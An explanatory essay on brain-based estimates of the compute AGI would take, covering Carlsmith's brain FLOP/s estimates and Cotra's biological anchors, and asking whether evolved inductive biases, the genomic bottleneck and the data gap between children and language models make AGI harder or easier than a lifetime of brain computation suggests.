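# Do brain-based estimates of AGI compute suggest that AGI is easier or harder than it looks?

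## What do brain-based estimates of AGI compute measure?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do about the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Nobody has established how much computation it takes to build one. The human brain does this work with a finite amount of computation, so forecasters have long estimated that amount and then worked out when a machine could compute as much. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of this kind, which focused mainly on when available hardware would equal a brain.

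Two 2020 reports from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, took the idea further, and much of the later argument starts from them. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the processing speed that would be enough to do what a brain does. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built on his analysis to estimate a different quantity, the computation needed to train a machine of that ability. Her target was transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. This isn't quite AGI, since a system might transform the economy without matching people at everything, but the two are close enough for estimates this uncertain.

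Brain-based estimates of AGI compute could be too low or too high. People are born with learning biases that evolution supplied, and the computation of one lifetime leaves out the computation evolution used to find them. Part of the brain runs the body instead of thinking. Developers also train language models to predict the text of everyone who wrote online, which is a different task from being one person. How much these differences affect an estimate depends on what it measures.

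### Running compute and training compute

The unit throughout is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by 15 zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished system uses while it works. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers spend to produce the system. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's work for lay readers, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. A neural network starts in a random state and makes a guess about an example. The training program compares the guess with the right answer, adjusts the network's wiring a little, and repeats this process millions of times. The adjustable numbers in that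 wiring are the network's parameters, which people often compare with the synapses of a brain.

Training a network can take far more compute than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image. Training it took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times more.

This is why older forecasts, which only compared hardware with brains, left so much open. In 2020, a V100 graphics processor cost around $10,000 and delivered about 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer delivered about 4e17. By Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, hardware fast enough to run something as capable as a brain already existed, but nobody had the software. This sets aside memory and the speed of moving data around, which he warns are separate limits. In machine learning, training produces software that nobody knows how to write by hand,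 so the next question is how much compute training would take.

### The brain's running compute

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate the brain's FLOP/s. He gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the compute needed to model the activity of brain cells, event by event. The brain has about 1e11 neurons, connected by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and an average synapse receives perhaps 0.1 to 1 of these per second. In total, synapses therefore receive 1e13 to 1e15 spikes per second.

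Carlsmith estimates that imitating the arrival of one signal at a synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP. One FLOP is enough to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving cell, while 100 leaves room for the way the synapse's effect unfolds over time and for the changes that underlie learning. Across the whole brain, this comes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Computing whether each neuron fires adds a similar amount, since 1e11 neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each also comes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He judged that the brain's other signals, such as those involving hormone-like messengers and glia (non-neuronal cells), probably don't add much, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed, though he calls his look at them cursory.

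The result depends heavily on the assumed spike rate. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which would raise the result a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith used a lower rate mainly because of the brain's energy limits. By Lennie's 2003 accounting, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose task machines can already approximate, and scales up to the whole brain. An efficient image classifier of the time used about 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise around ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then assumes that such recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, that the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times more compute than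 the classifier used. This gives an estimate of 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He says he more or less made up the inputs, and other inputs he considered give estimates from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s. He considers the result weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary FLOP erase bits, so a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7e21 FLOP/s. Matching a brain could take more than that, because the brain need not be doing anything that resembles a FLOP, but various experts (though not all) told Carlsmith that the true requirement is probably orders of magnitude lower. Finally, the communication method starts from the traffic of signals inside the brain and applies the ratio of traffic to computation found in ordinary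 computers. The research group AI Impacts got about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s this way, which Carlsmith reports but did not check.

Carlsmith concludes that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is a plausible range for what is enough to match the human brain's task performance, that 1e15 is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. The minimum could be much lower. He compares the task to counting the bricks in the only bridge you know, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a cleverer design would need far fewer.

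The estimate could be far too high or far too low. Someone who applied the mechanistic method to a V100 without understanding the chip might budget one FLOP per transistor per clock tick and get 2e19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip delivers. But updating every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, would by itself raise the estimate for the brain to 1e17 or 1e18 FLOP/s. One 2020 attempt to imitate a single neuron in detail needed about 1e10 FLOP/s, and multiplying that by 1e11 neurons gives 1e21. Carlsmith stresses that neuroscience has no consensus on any of this.

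### From a working brain to a lifetime of learning

Cotra's starting thought was that a brain also goes through something like training. A newborn can do very little cognitive work and an adult can do a great deal, and the brain computes the whole time in between. The lifetime anchor is the total of that computation. (An "anchor" is a biological quantity that serves as the starting point for an estimate of training compute.) She took about 32 years, or 1e9 seconds, as the time an intelligent person needs to get from infancy to peak productivity, and about 1e15 FLOP/s as the speed of the brain:

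1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The lifetime anchor depends much more on the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s than on the choice of 32 years. Counting only the first 20 years would cut the total by less than half. But the total is proportional to the brain's FLOP/s, and Carlsmith's plausible range for that speed gives totals from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. A correction of a factor of two or three is small compared with that range.

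Cotra estimates that AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing program whose training run used the most compute of any in 2019, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. The raw lifetime figure was therefore about ten times what a company had already used. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra uses in one example and calls optimistic for 2020, the lifetime amount of compute would have cost about $10 million.

### Cotra's six anchors

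Cotra thought the lifetime figure was unlikely to be the right guide, and she also used five other anchors. The largest is the evolution anchor, the computation that all nervous systems have done since the first neurons, which she estimated at about 1e41 FLOP. A 2022 visual guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI describes this anchor as treating evolution as one very big search that eventually stumbled on the human brain.

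Between these extremes lie three neural-network anchors, and they work differently. Cotra assumed a network that runs on about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain. (A subjective second is the time a system takes to process what a person would process in one second. For a language model that is three or four words.) She gave the network about 3e14 parameters, in line with the usual ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks. Then:

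training compute = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points

The number of data points a network needs grows roughly as its parameter count to the power 0.8, so ten times as many parameters require about six times as many data points.

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. It is very short for predicting the next word of a text, but might be months or years for getting better at learning new professions.

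The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The table lists all six anchors in order of the compute they require, with the probability Cotra assigned to each.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation close to that of one brain from birth to about 32, adjusted upwards | 1e27, then 1e28 after an update against cheap training runs | 5% |
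| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale running compute, about 7.5e8 parameters, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
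| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

(The weights follow Cotra's own text. Epoch AI's guide has those for the short and long horizons the other way round.)

These numbers apply to 2020 algorithms. Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the compute required over time, so a later training run that succeeds with less compute than one of these medians would not by itself refute the anchor.

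If we add up the weights on Cotra's anchors, starting with the one that needs the least compute, the total passes one half at the medium-horizon anchor. This puts her central view at around 1e34 FLOP, about ten orders of magnitude above the raw lifetime figure, though the method is rough because the anchors are broad, overlapping distributions. Karnofsky estimates that training a network ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days to months per try would have cost about a million trillion dollars at prices of the time, more than all the wealth in the world.

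Most of the spread among the neural-network anchors comes from horizon length, which Cotra named as her biggest source of uncertainty. She bases her argument for long horizons on evolution. A transformative system would probably need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, but standard training methods are far less efficient and had not improved much in decades. Natural selection presumably tuned the human ability to learn over many generations, each lasting months or years, so training a system to have the same ability might require waiting about as long for each piece of feedback.

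Several researchers instead told her that learning to predict what comes next would take nearly all the compute. In a language model, this is next-token prediction. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and is scored immediately against the token that actually follows. If a system that predicts well needs little more compute to learn everything else, the effective horizon is very short and the estimate drops by several orders of magnitude. Karnofsky thought the report erred towards overestimating on this point.

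### Why Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand

Even when she supposed for the sake of argument that the lifetime anchor was the best guide, Cotra did not leave it at 1e24. She put the median about 1,000 times higher, at 1e27 FLOP, for four reasons:

- Machine-learning systems already train on far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, around 100 lifetimes of reading at human speed. OpenAI Five, which plays the game Dota, used about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar about 10,000. None of these systems was anywhere near transformative.
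- Size counts twice. A network that uses ten times the brain's FLOP/s costs ten times as much for each second of training, and it also tends to have more parameters, which call for more data. One order of magnitude in running compute becomes about two in training compute.
- Training resembles manufacture more than it resembles operation. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to the project, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. Human products typically did 10 to 1,000 times worse on energy use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on the cost of making them.
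- Babies may be born with "baked-in priors" from evolution: a sense of what faces look like, of how language is structured, of objects as things with edges, of simple physics. Even if such priors are fairly easy to give to a machine, finding out how may take trial runs, or the machine may need extra training to catch up.

The last item is a claim about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others before it has seen the data. It is the only one of the four that refers directly to what a newborn inherits from evolution. But it may overlap with the first item, the comparison of lifetimes, which is about data efficiency, or how much a learner achieves with a given amount of data. A learner with well-chosen biases needs less data, so inborn biases might explain part of the gap between GPT-3 and a child. If so, a forecaster who multiplied a penalty for the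 missing biases by a penalty for the extra data would count those biases twice.

Cotra chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", in her words, rather than by multiplying together a factor for each of the four reasons. Her point about size could account for most of it alone. If the machine must run at ten times the brain's speed, as she assumed elsewhere, that already gives a factor of about 100. Her estimate therefore doesn't show how much harder she thought evolution's head start makes the problem. She was also very unsure of the total. Her distribution around the factor of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and leans towards higher compute requirements.

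She also thought the lifetime anchor could hold, even with a brain-sized network, if researchers managed fairly easily to design a large model that learns some transformative task as efficiently as a human baby learns. She noted that this might involve building in the priors by hand. Her 5% partly reflects how likely she thought researchers were to manage this.

### What "easier" and "harder" mean

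The natural baseline for how hard AGI looks is the raw lifetime anchor of 1e24 FLOP, because most people would start by multiplying how fast the brain runs by how long it takes to grow up. A consideration counts as "harder" if it raises the training compute needed for AGI above that figure, and as "easier" if it lowers it. Cotra's adjusted medians of 1e27 and 1e28 would make a poor baseline because they already include a guess about inborn biases. Both terms refer only to compute, so an AGI that needs little of it could still be a long way off if nobody finds the right design.

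Whether evolved biases make AGI harder or easier than an estimate suggests depends on the estimate's baseline. They make it harder than the lifetime anchor suggests. That anchor counts the 1e24 FLOP a child's brain uses to learn, but leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the biases the brain starts with. A developer who starts from a blank network has to make up for those missing biases with more training, more data or more experiments.

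Relative to the evolution anchor, the same biases make AGI easier. The anchor assumes that a developer must run the entire search, starting from something as primitive as a randomly connected net of a few dozen cells, and Cotra describes it as assuming that human-designed methods do very little to shorten that search. Any bias that the developer can build in, copy or find with less computation reduces the total compute required. Cotra believed that there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on natural selection, but she left the median at 1e41, partly to keep the report simple and partly to offset compute requirements she might have missed. Karnofsky similarly calls the evolution analysis "very conservative", on the grounds that machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's kind of trial and error.

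Suppose, for illustration, that a machine with the right inborn biases would need 1e24 FLOP for its lifetime learning, and that giving it those biases takes 1e30 FLOP. Two people who accepted both figures could still disagree about whether AGI is harder or easier than it looked, because they started from different anchors. AGI would seem a million times harder to someone who began with the lifetime anchor, and a hundred billion times easier to someone who began with the evolution anchor.

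## How much of human learning ability did evolution supply?

The claim that evolved biases make AGI harder than the lifetime anchor suggests rests on three premises:

1. People learn quickly partly because evolution supplied them with inductive biases that suit the world they live in.
2. A machine that starts without these biases has to get them, or something as good, from somewhere else.
3. Getting them takes computation that the lifetime anchor leaves out.

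If all three are true, 1e24 FLOP is too low. The size of the underestimate depends on how much evolution supplied and how much compute it would take to replace. Even a large set of biases would take little compute to replace if developers could copy it, while even a small one could take a great deal if nobody knew where to look.

Every learner needs some inductive bias. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. But a polynomial with five adjustable coefficients can pass through those four numbers and any fifth number, such as 42, so the first four don't determine the next. A learner that favours straight lines will say 10, but will do badly on 2, 4, 8, 16. Zador also points to the no-free-lunch theorem, by which every learning method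 does poorly on some kinds of data. So people certainly have inductive biases, but it's uncertain how closely those biases fit the human world and how much learning they save.

### The forms an evolved bias can take

An inherited bias need not be a piece of knowledge. It can sit in at least five places:

- Initial wiring can hold a ready-made response. Mice have a circuit in the brainstem, at the base of the brain, that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. Steven Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), gives this as a case where the brainstem handles a complete behaviour by itself.
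- The layout of regions determines what each part of the brain has to learn from. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has 180 distinguishable areas by one count, and they connect to the senses and to each other in systematic ways.
- Learning rules determine how experience changes the connections. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest. As Zador points out, they inherit the tendency to make such maps but have to learn what goes on each one.
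- Drives and rewards define what counts as success. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge a good song but holds no instructions for singing one. The bird can then learn by trial and error, with its inborn taste as the feedback. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, proposes that evolution built many specialised training signals of this sort for different parts of the cortex.
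- Timing determines when an animal learns a thing easily. Konrad Lorenz found that newly hatched geese attach themselves to a suitable moving object they meet in a short period after hatching. Zador's slides for a talk, *Critique of Pure Learning*, list this imprinting among the innate priors that speed up learning.

Only some of what evolution supplied matters for AGI. A machine that does cognitive work doesn't need a circuit for fleeing from birds, but a good learning rule might help it a great deal. Counting inborn behaviours therefore doesn't measure how much of evolution's contribution a developer would have to replace.

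### How much a genome can hold

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can pass on through DNA. Human DNA has about 3e9 nucleotides. Each is one of four types and so carries at most two bits, which means the genome holds at most about 6e9 bits, or 7.5e8 bytes.

A full list of the brain's wiring would name the target of every synapse. Identifying one of 1e11 neurons takes about 37 bits, since 2^37 is a little over 1e11. Zador calculates that the list would take 3.7e15 bits for 1e14 synapses, and 1e15 synapses would need ten times as many. The genome is therefore about 600,000 to 6 million times too small to hold the list, even if it stored nothing else and the list left out the strength of each connection.

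A mouse's genome is also too small to list all the wiring in its brain. *Constructive connectomics* (2022) estimates that a naive record of that wiring would take roughly 10 terabytes, more than ten thousand times what a mouse or human genome can hold. Very simple animals have genomes large enough for such a record. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with one bit for every possible pair of its neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome could hold about 200 million. In an inbred strain, the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

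A large brain's genome must therefore hold rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. Rules can be very compact. For example, a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours is enough to wire a grid of any size, though only in a simple, repetitive pattern.

This rules out the idea that people inherit anything like a finished adult brain, but evolution could still have supplied a lot. A genome of 7.5e8 bytes is tiny next to a list of synapses, but it's very long for a computer program, and it could include a lot of specific information about faces, objects or grammar. The 7.5e8 bytes are an upper limit on the information it holds about the brain, because the same genome also has to build the rest of the body. Cotra noted that a more careful estimate would account for what fraction of the genome is relevant to the brain, but she didn't attempt one.

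### Passing a network through a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck", and he suspects the mismatch is useful. Genomes can be much larger than ours (one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large), so evolution could presumably have given us a larger one. A tight limit may favour general wiring rules that work in many situations over details that suit only one.

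He also argues that a child's learning starts from what evolution has already found, whereas training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and learning. He suggests that the standard training method, supervised learning, could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, 2024) tests whether a small set of wiring rules can encode a useful ability. It uses two networks. The large one does a task, such as reading handwritten digits. The small one acts as the genome. It takes binary labels for two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons produces the whole large network.

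The researchers gave the large network random weights and trained it briefly on the task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, used its imperfect copy as the large network's new starting weights, and repeated the cycle (500 times for the digits). Finally, they measured how well the large network performed using the weights from the small one, with no further training. On both tasks in the table, guessing would get 10% right.

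| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

They also tried it on BeamRider, a video game in which the player shoots enemy ships. The large network had 3.3 million parameters and started out with nearly the full trained performance even at about 3,500-fold compression.

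So a short set of wiring rules can encode a real ability. But the argument about the lifetime anchor depends on biases that make learning faster, and the results on that were mixed. With the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher accuracy and then improved along the same curve as a network with random starting weights, which was less than the researchers had expected. When they moved a network's inherited weights from digits to pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a random network, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspect that the digit task was too simple to teach anything general about images.

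Moving from photographs to house numbers worked much better. A network with random starting weights needed about 20 passes through the data, while one with inherited weights needed about one. Copying every weight worked equally well but used 92 times as many numbers. The researchers also scrambled the weights that the small network had produced for the digit task. Initial accuracy fell to chance, but the network still learned markedly faster. Starting weights can apparently speed up learning even when they hold no usable knowledge of the task.

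A brain would need compression by a factor of around a million, far more than in this experiment. The experiment also doesn't show how evolution could find such rules. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step in the direction that reduces its errors. They chose it for efficiency, but evolution has no such gradient to follow. Ordinary training on the task found the ability, and the small network learned to store it.

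### How much data the missing biases could cost

The small size of the genome also limits how much extra loss an ideal learner could have from starting without evolution's biases. Suppose a learner reads a sequence of symbols and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, as a language model does. If it gave probability p to the symbol that came next, its loss on that symbol is −log2(p) bits, so the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,024. The total loss on a sequence x is the sum of these losses. Because the probabilities multiply along the sequence, this sum equals −log2 of the probability that the learner gave to x as a whole.

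A Bayesian mixture is a learner that considers many hypotheses at once. Here each hypothesis h is a complete method of prediction, which may itself learn as it goes. The mixture gives each hypothesis a prior weight w(h), with all the weights adding up to 1, and so assigns the sequence this probability:

M(x) = sum over all h of w(h) × P_h(x)

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. If a particular hypothesis has weight 2^(−B), then:

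M(x) ≥ 2^(−B) × P_h(x)

Taking −log2 of both sides turns the inequality round:

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 P_h(x) + B

The mixture's total loss is therefore at most B bits more than that of a learner that starts with the hypothesis. This holds for any sequence of any length. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, B is 10. If one of them always predicts with certainty and is always right, the mixture can lose one bit on a prediction at most ten times, because each such loss removes half of the remaining weight.

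Now suppose the hypothesis is a learner with all of evolution's biases built in. If describing it takes 6e9 bits, as many as the genome holds, and the prior gives each B-bit description a weight of 2^(−B), then the mixture loses at most 6e9 bits in total by not starting with those biases. That averages at most 0.02 bits per token over GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, or 0.0006 bits per token over 10 trillion tokens.

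The same limit is much looser over a single lifetime. By Cotra's figures, GPT-3's training text amounts to about 100 lifetimes of reading, so one lifetime is about 3e9 tokens. Over that many tokens, 6e9 bits is 2 bits per token, and losing 2 bits per token would cut the probability assigned to every correct token to a quarter. A genome's worth of bias could therefore make a large difference to someone who learns from one lifetime of text, but hardly any, on average, to a machine that reads thousands of lifetimes of it. This calculation doesn't settle how much the amounts of language that children and language models actually learn from differ, which has to be measured.

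Even as a statement about data, the bound could be too low or too high. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and a genome is written for a living cell that already contains the machinery to carry out its instructions. A computer program that did the same job might need extra bits for that machinery. It might also need far fewer bits, since much of what the genome describes is irrelevant to learning.

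The low average could also hide large failures. Suppose the evolved biases matter on only one token in a thousand, perhaps where a hard piece of reasoning concludes. That would be 3e8 tokens in GPT-3's training text, and 6e9 bits spread over them is 20 bits each. The learner could then give the right answer a probability a million times too low on each of those tokens and still stay within the bound.

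More importantly for AGI forecasts, the bound limits the data needed but not the compute. To run the mixture exactly, a machine would have to run every hypothesis. There are 2^(6e9) possible descriptions of 6e9 bits, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. The evolution anchor, 1e41 FLOP, has 42 digits. Real training instead uses gradient descent, which changes one network a little at a time, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that it will reach the hypothesis the mixture would have favoured.

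### Inborn knowledge or an inborn way to learn

We can't infer from capacity limits alone what evolution put in the genome. Zador argues that evolution encoded a great deal of animal behaviour there. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt from the start, so neither has had time to learn much. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

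There is also some evidence of this kind for abilities that are more cognitive. Zador cites findings that human infants can discriminate faces soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first encounter them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) lists recognizing face-like shapes in the womb among the abilities that seem hard-coded. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke go further and propose that infants have "core knowledge", inborn systems for thinking about subjects such as objects, number and other agents. Cotra's example of a baby who already expects objects to have edges is a claim of this sort.

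But a colt's innate ability to walk is very different from human reasoning. Zador himself calls humans an outlier because they spend perhaps more time learning than any other animal. Shuvaev and colleagues describe the role of innate structure as hotly debated for human language but less controversial for the behaviour of other animals.

Byrnes proposes that the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex) learn from scratch. They make up about 90% of the brain's volume and include the parts he considers most relevant to AGI. By "from scratch" he means that their output is at first no more useful to the animal than chance, like the output of an artificial network with random weights. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates the body, are useful from birth.

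In Byrnes's picture the cortex inherits its learning rules, large-scale layout and sensitive periods, so it isn't a blank slate, and the brainstem supplies some of the signals that train it. He attributes a newborn's useful behaviour to the brainstem and hypothalamus, so a baby can look at faces without having any concept of a face in its cortex. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gradually takes over during the first year and beyond.

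He is also wary of the infant experiments. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues. Even when an ability is real, the infant may have learned it. By three months a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and it could have learned some things in the womb.

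One of Byrnes's arguments relies on the genome's limited capacity. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in a huge number of ways. He doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte determines all their connections, and genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the combinations are locally random, the genome can't encode what each one means, so the cells that receive them have to learn it.

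Byrnes is quite confident in his hypothesis, mostly, he says, because of how well it has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That's difficult for anyone else to check. He isn't sure how many neuroscientists would agree, and expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby.

Experiments on ferrets tested more directly whether a cortical area comes prepared for one sense. Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1990) found that the auditory cortex then contained a two-dimensional map of the retina in place of its usual one-dimensional map of sound frequency. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues,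 1992) found cells there that responded selectively to the angle and direction of moving lines, as cells in the visual cortex do. Members of the same group later showed rewired ferrets a light that only the rewired pathway could detect, and the ferrets responded as if they had seen it rather than heard it.

The rewired auditory cortex processed vision less well than a normal visual cortex does. Its cells responded more weakly than normal visual cells and to larger patches of the scene. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) found that cells with the same preferred angle grouped together, as they do in normal visual cortex, but in a less orderly map. The ferrets also saw less sharply through this pathway.

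These results are evidence against the idea that the auditory cortex depends on innate, detailed knowledge of sound. They fit Byrnes's view that the whole cortex uses much the same learning method and that each area's input largely determines what it does. But the remaining differences suggest that each area's inherited structure matters too. Even if the whole cortex shares a learning method, that method could be an elaborate product of evolution, and moving the input from one area to another wouldn't reveal that.

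The disagreement between Zador and Byrnes matters less for the lifetime anchor than it might seem, because both hold that evolution supplied something important to learning. Evidence for inborn behaviour in animals is strong, but evidence for detailed inborn knowledge in the human cortex is much weaker. The best case for an evolved head start in human cognition therefore rests on learning rules, layout and rewards. Byrnes expects the learning rules to be fairly simple, because people invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything in their ancestors' environment. It's hard to see how a collection of special-purpose tricks could do that.

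Some of the human head start may come from culture rather than the genome. Zador suggests in his slides that people may not be much better learners than other apes, and that they owe their recent success to culture, which passes knowledge from one generation to the next. If that's right, a machine can get part of the head start by learning from text.

### Cotra's genome anchor

Cotra tried to estimate compute from the size of the genome. She thought that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, a far smaller space than that of all possible large brains, and that researchers might be able to do the same. Her genome anchor therefore gives a brain-scale machine only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. It keeps the long horizon, averaging about 5 subjective years per data point, so its median of 3e33 FLOP corresponds to roughly 2 billion data points.

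Cotra considered two versions of this idea. In one, researchers design a machine with a genome-like set of parameters. She was quite sceptical of this, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in existing networks. If such designs were easy to find, developers would probably have used them already to save money. To find one, they would have to learn how the genome directs brain growth, or invent something equally effective without that knowledge. She also saw very little evidence that gradient descent could search a space of such parameters.

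In the other version, developers train an ordinary large network, and the size of the genome only limits how many of its training examples need years of feedback. Cotra found this more plausible, but she thought it conflicted with what researchers had achieved by 2020. Mice have genomes about the same size as ours. She considered a model a tenth of the size of a mouse brain, which she supposed might be big enough to learn new video games as well as a person does. If the size of the genome determined the amount of training, with one subjective hour for each of 7.5e8 data points, training the model to do this would cost about $2.25 million, compared with about $200 million by her usual method. Many groups could have afforded that, yet nobody had a model that could pick up complex new games within minutes of play. She took this as substantial evidence against the anchor. It could also mean that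 researchers hadn't yet found the right training method.

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, is sceptical of the genome anchor for a different reason. He compares the genome to code, which people can write without a training run. He then assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is very different from today's networks and that people could understand once they found it, though he says he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions. Under them, he thinks a training run could plausibly cost less than $10 million, and that 1e24 FLOP may be more than enough, because a chip that runs the algorithm directly wouldn't have to simulate every neuron.

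### Short to write down, costly to find

The genome anchor and Byrnes's estimate differ by more than nine orders of magnitude, although both start from the idea that evolution's contribution is compact. Cotra's genome anchor counts the compute a machine would need to find the ability through billions of long trials. Byrnes assumes that researchers will work out the algorithm themselves, so his estimate counts only the compute for a lifetime of learning.

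Zador mentions a one-sentence rule that takes a large amount of training to carry out: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. An encryption key is a more extreme example of something short that can take a lot of computation to find. A 128-bit key fits in 16 bytes, but someone who has to guess it may need to try about 3e38 keys. At 300 FLOP per try, that would take as much computation as the evolution anchor.

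The biases that people inherit can't be as hard to find as a cryptographic key. A nearly correct key gives no hint that it's close, while natural selection could only build a brain through changes that mostly helped, or at least did little harm. The difficulty of finding these biases lies somewhere between that of reading off a known design and that of guessing a key, depending on how good the hints are and who is searching. The size of the genome, 6e9 bits, doesn't determine it.

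## What does the data gap between children and language models show?

Children learn a language from far fewer words than language models train on. Evolved biases may explain some of this gap, but so may differences in the kind of data children get, the size of their networks and the way they learn. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show how big a head start evolution gives children. A learner that needs more data also doesn't always need more computation.

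### Words heard and tokens read

Children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, according to a 2017 estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023). At that rate, a 13-year-old has heard 26 to 91 million words. Researchers usually round this up to 100 million.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard, but some recent models have used much more. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, this is 11 trillion words, or roughly 110,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

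Adults have seen more words than children, but still far fewer than language models. Reading for two hours a day at 250 words a minute adds about 11 million words a year, so a 32-year-old who reads this much might have taken in half a billion words. Someone who read at that speed day and night for 80 years would read about 10 billion words, a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training text.

A child's 100 million words are also far fewer than the 3 billion tokens in one of Cotra's lifetimes of reading, which assumes reading at full speed every second for 32 years. Over the words a child hears, a learner without the biases a genome could encode could lose up to 45 extra bits per token, more than it would lose by guessing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The size of the genome therefore doesn't limit how much of the data gap evolved biases could explain.

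The comparison is also unfair to the model because some of the extra text gives it broader knowledge instead of making up for slow learning. A model that has read 11 trillion words can answer questions about chemistry and law in dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can do.

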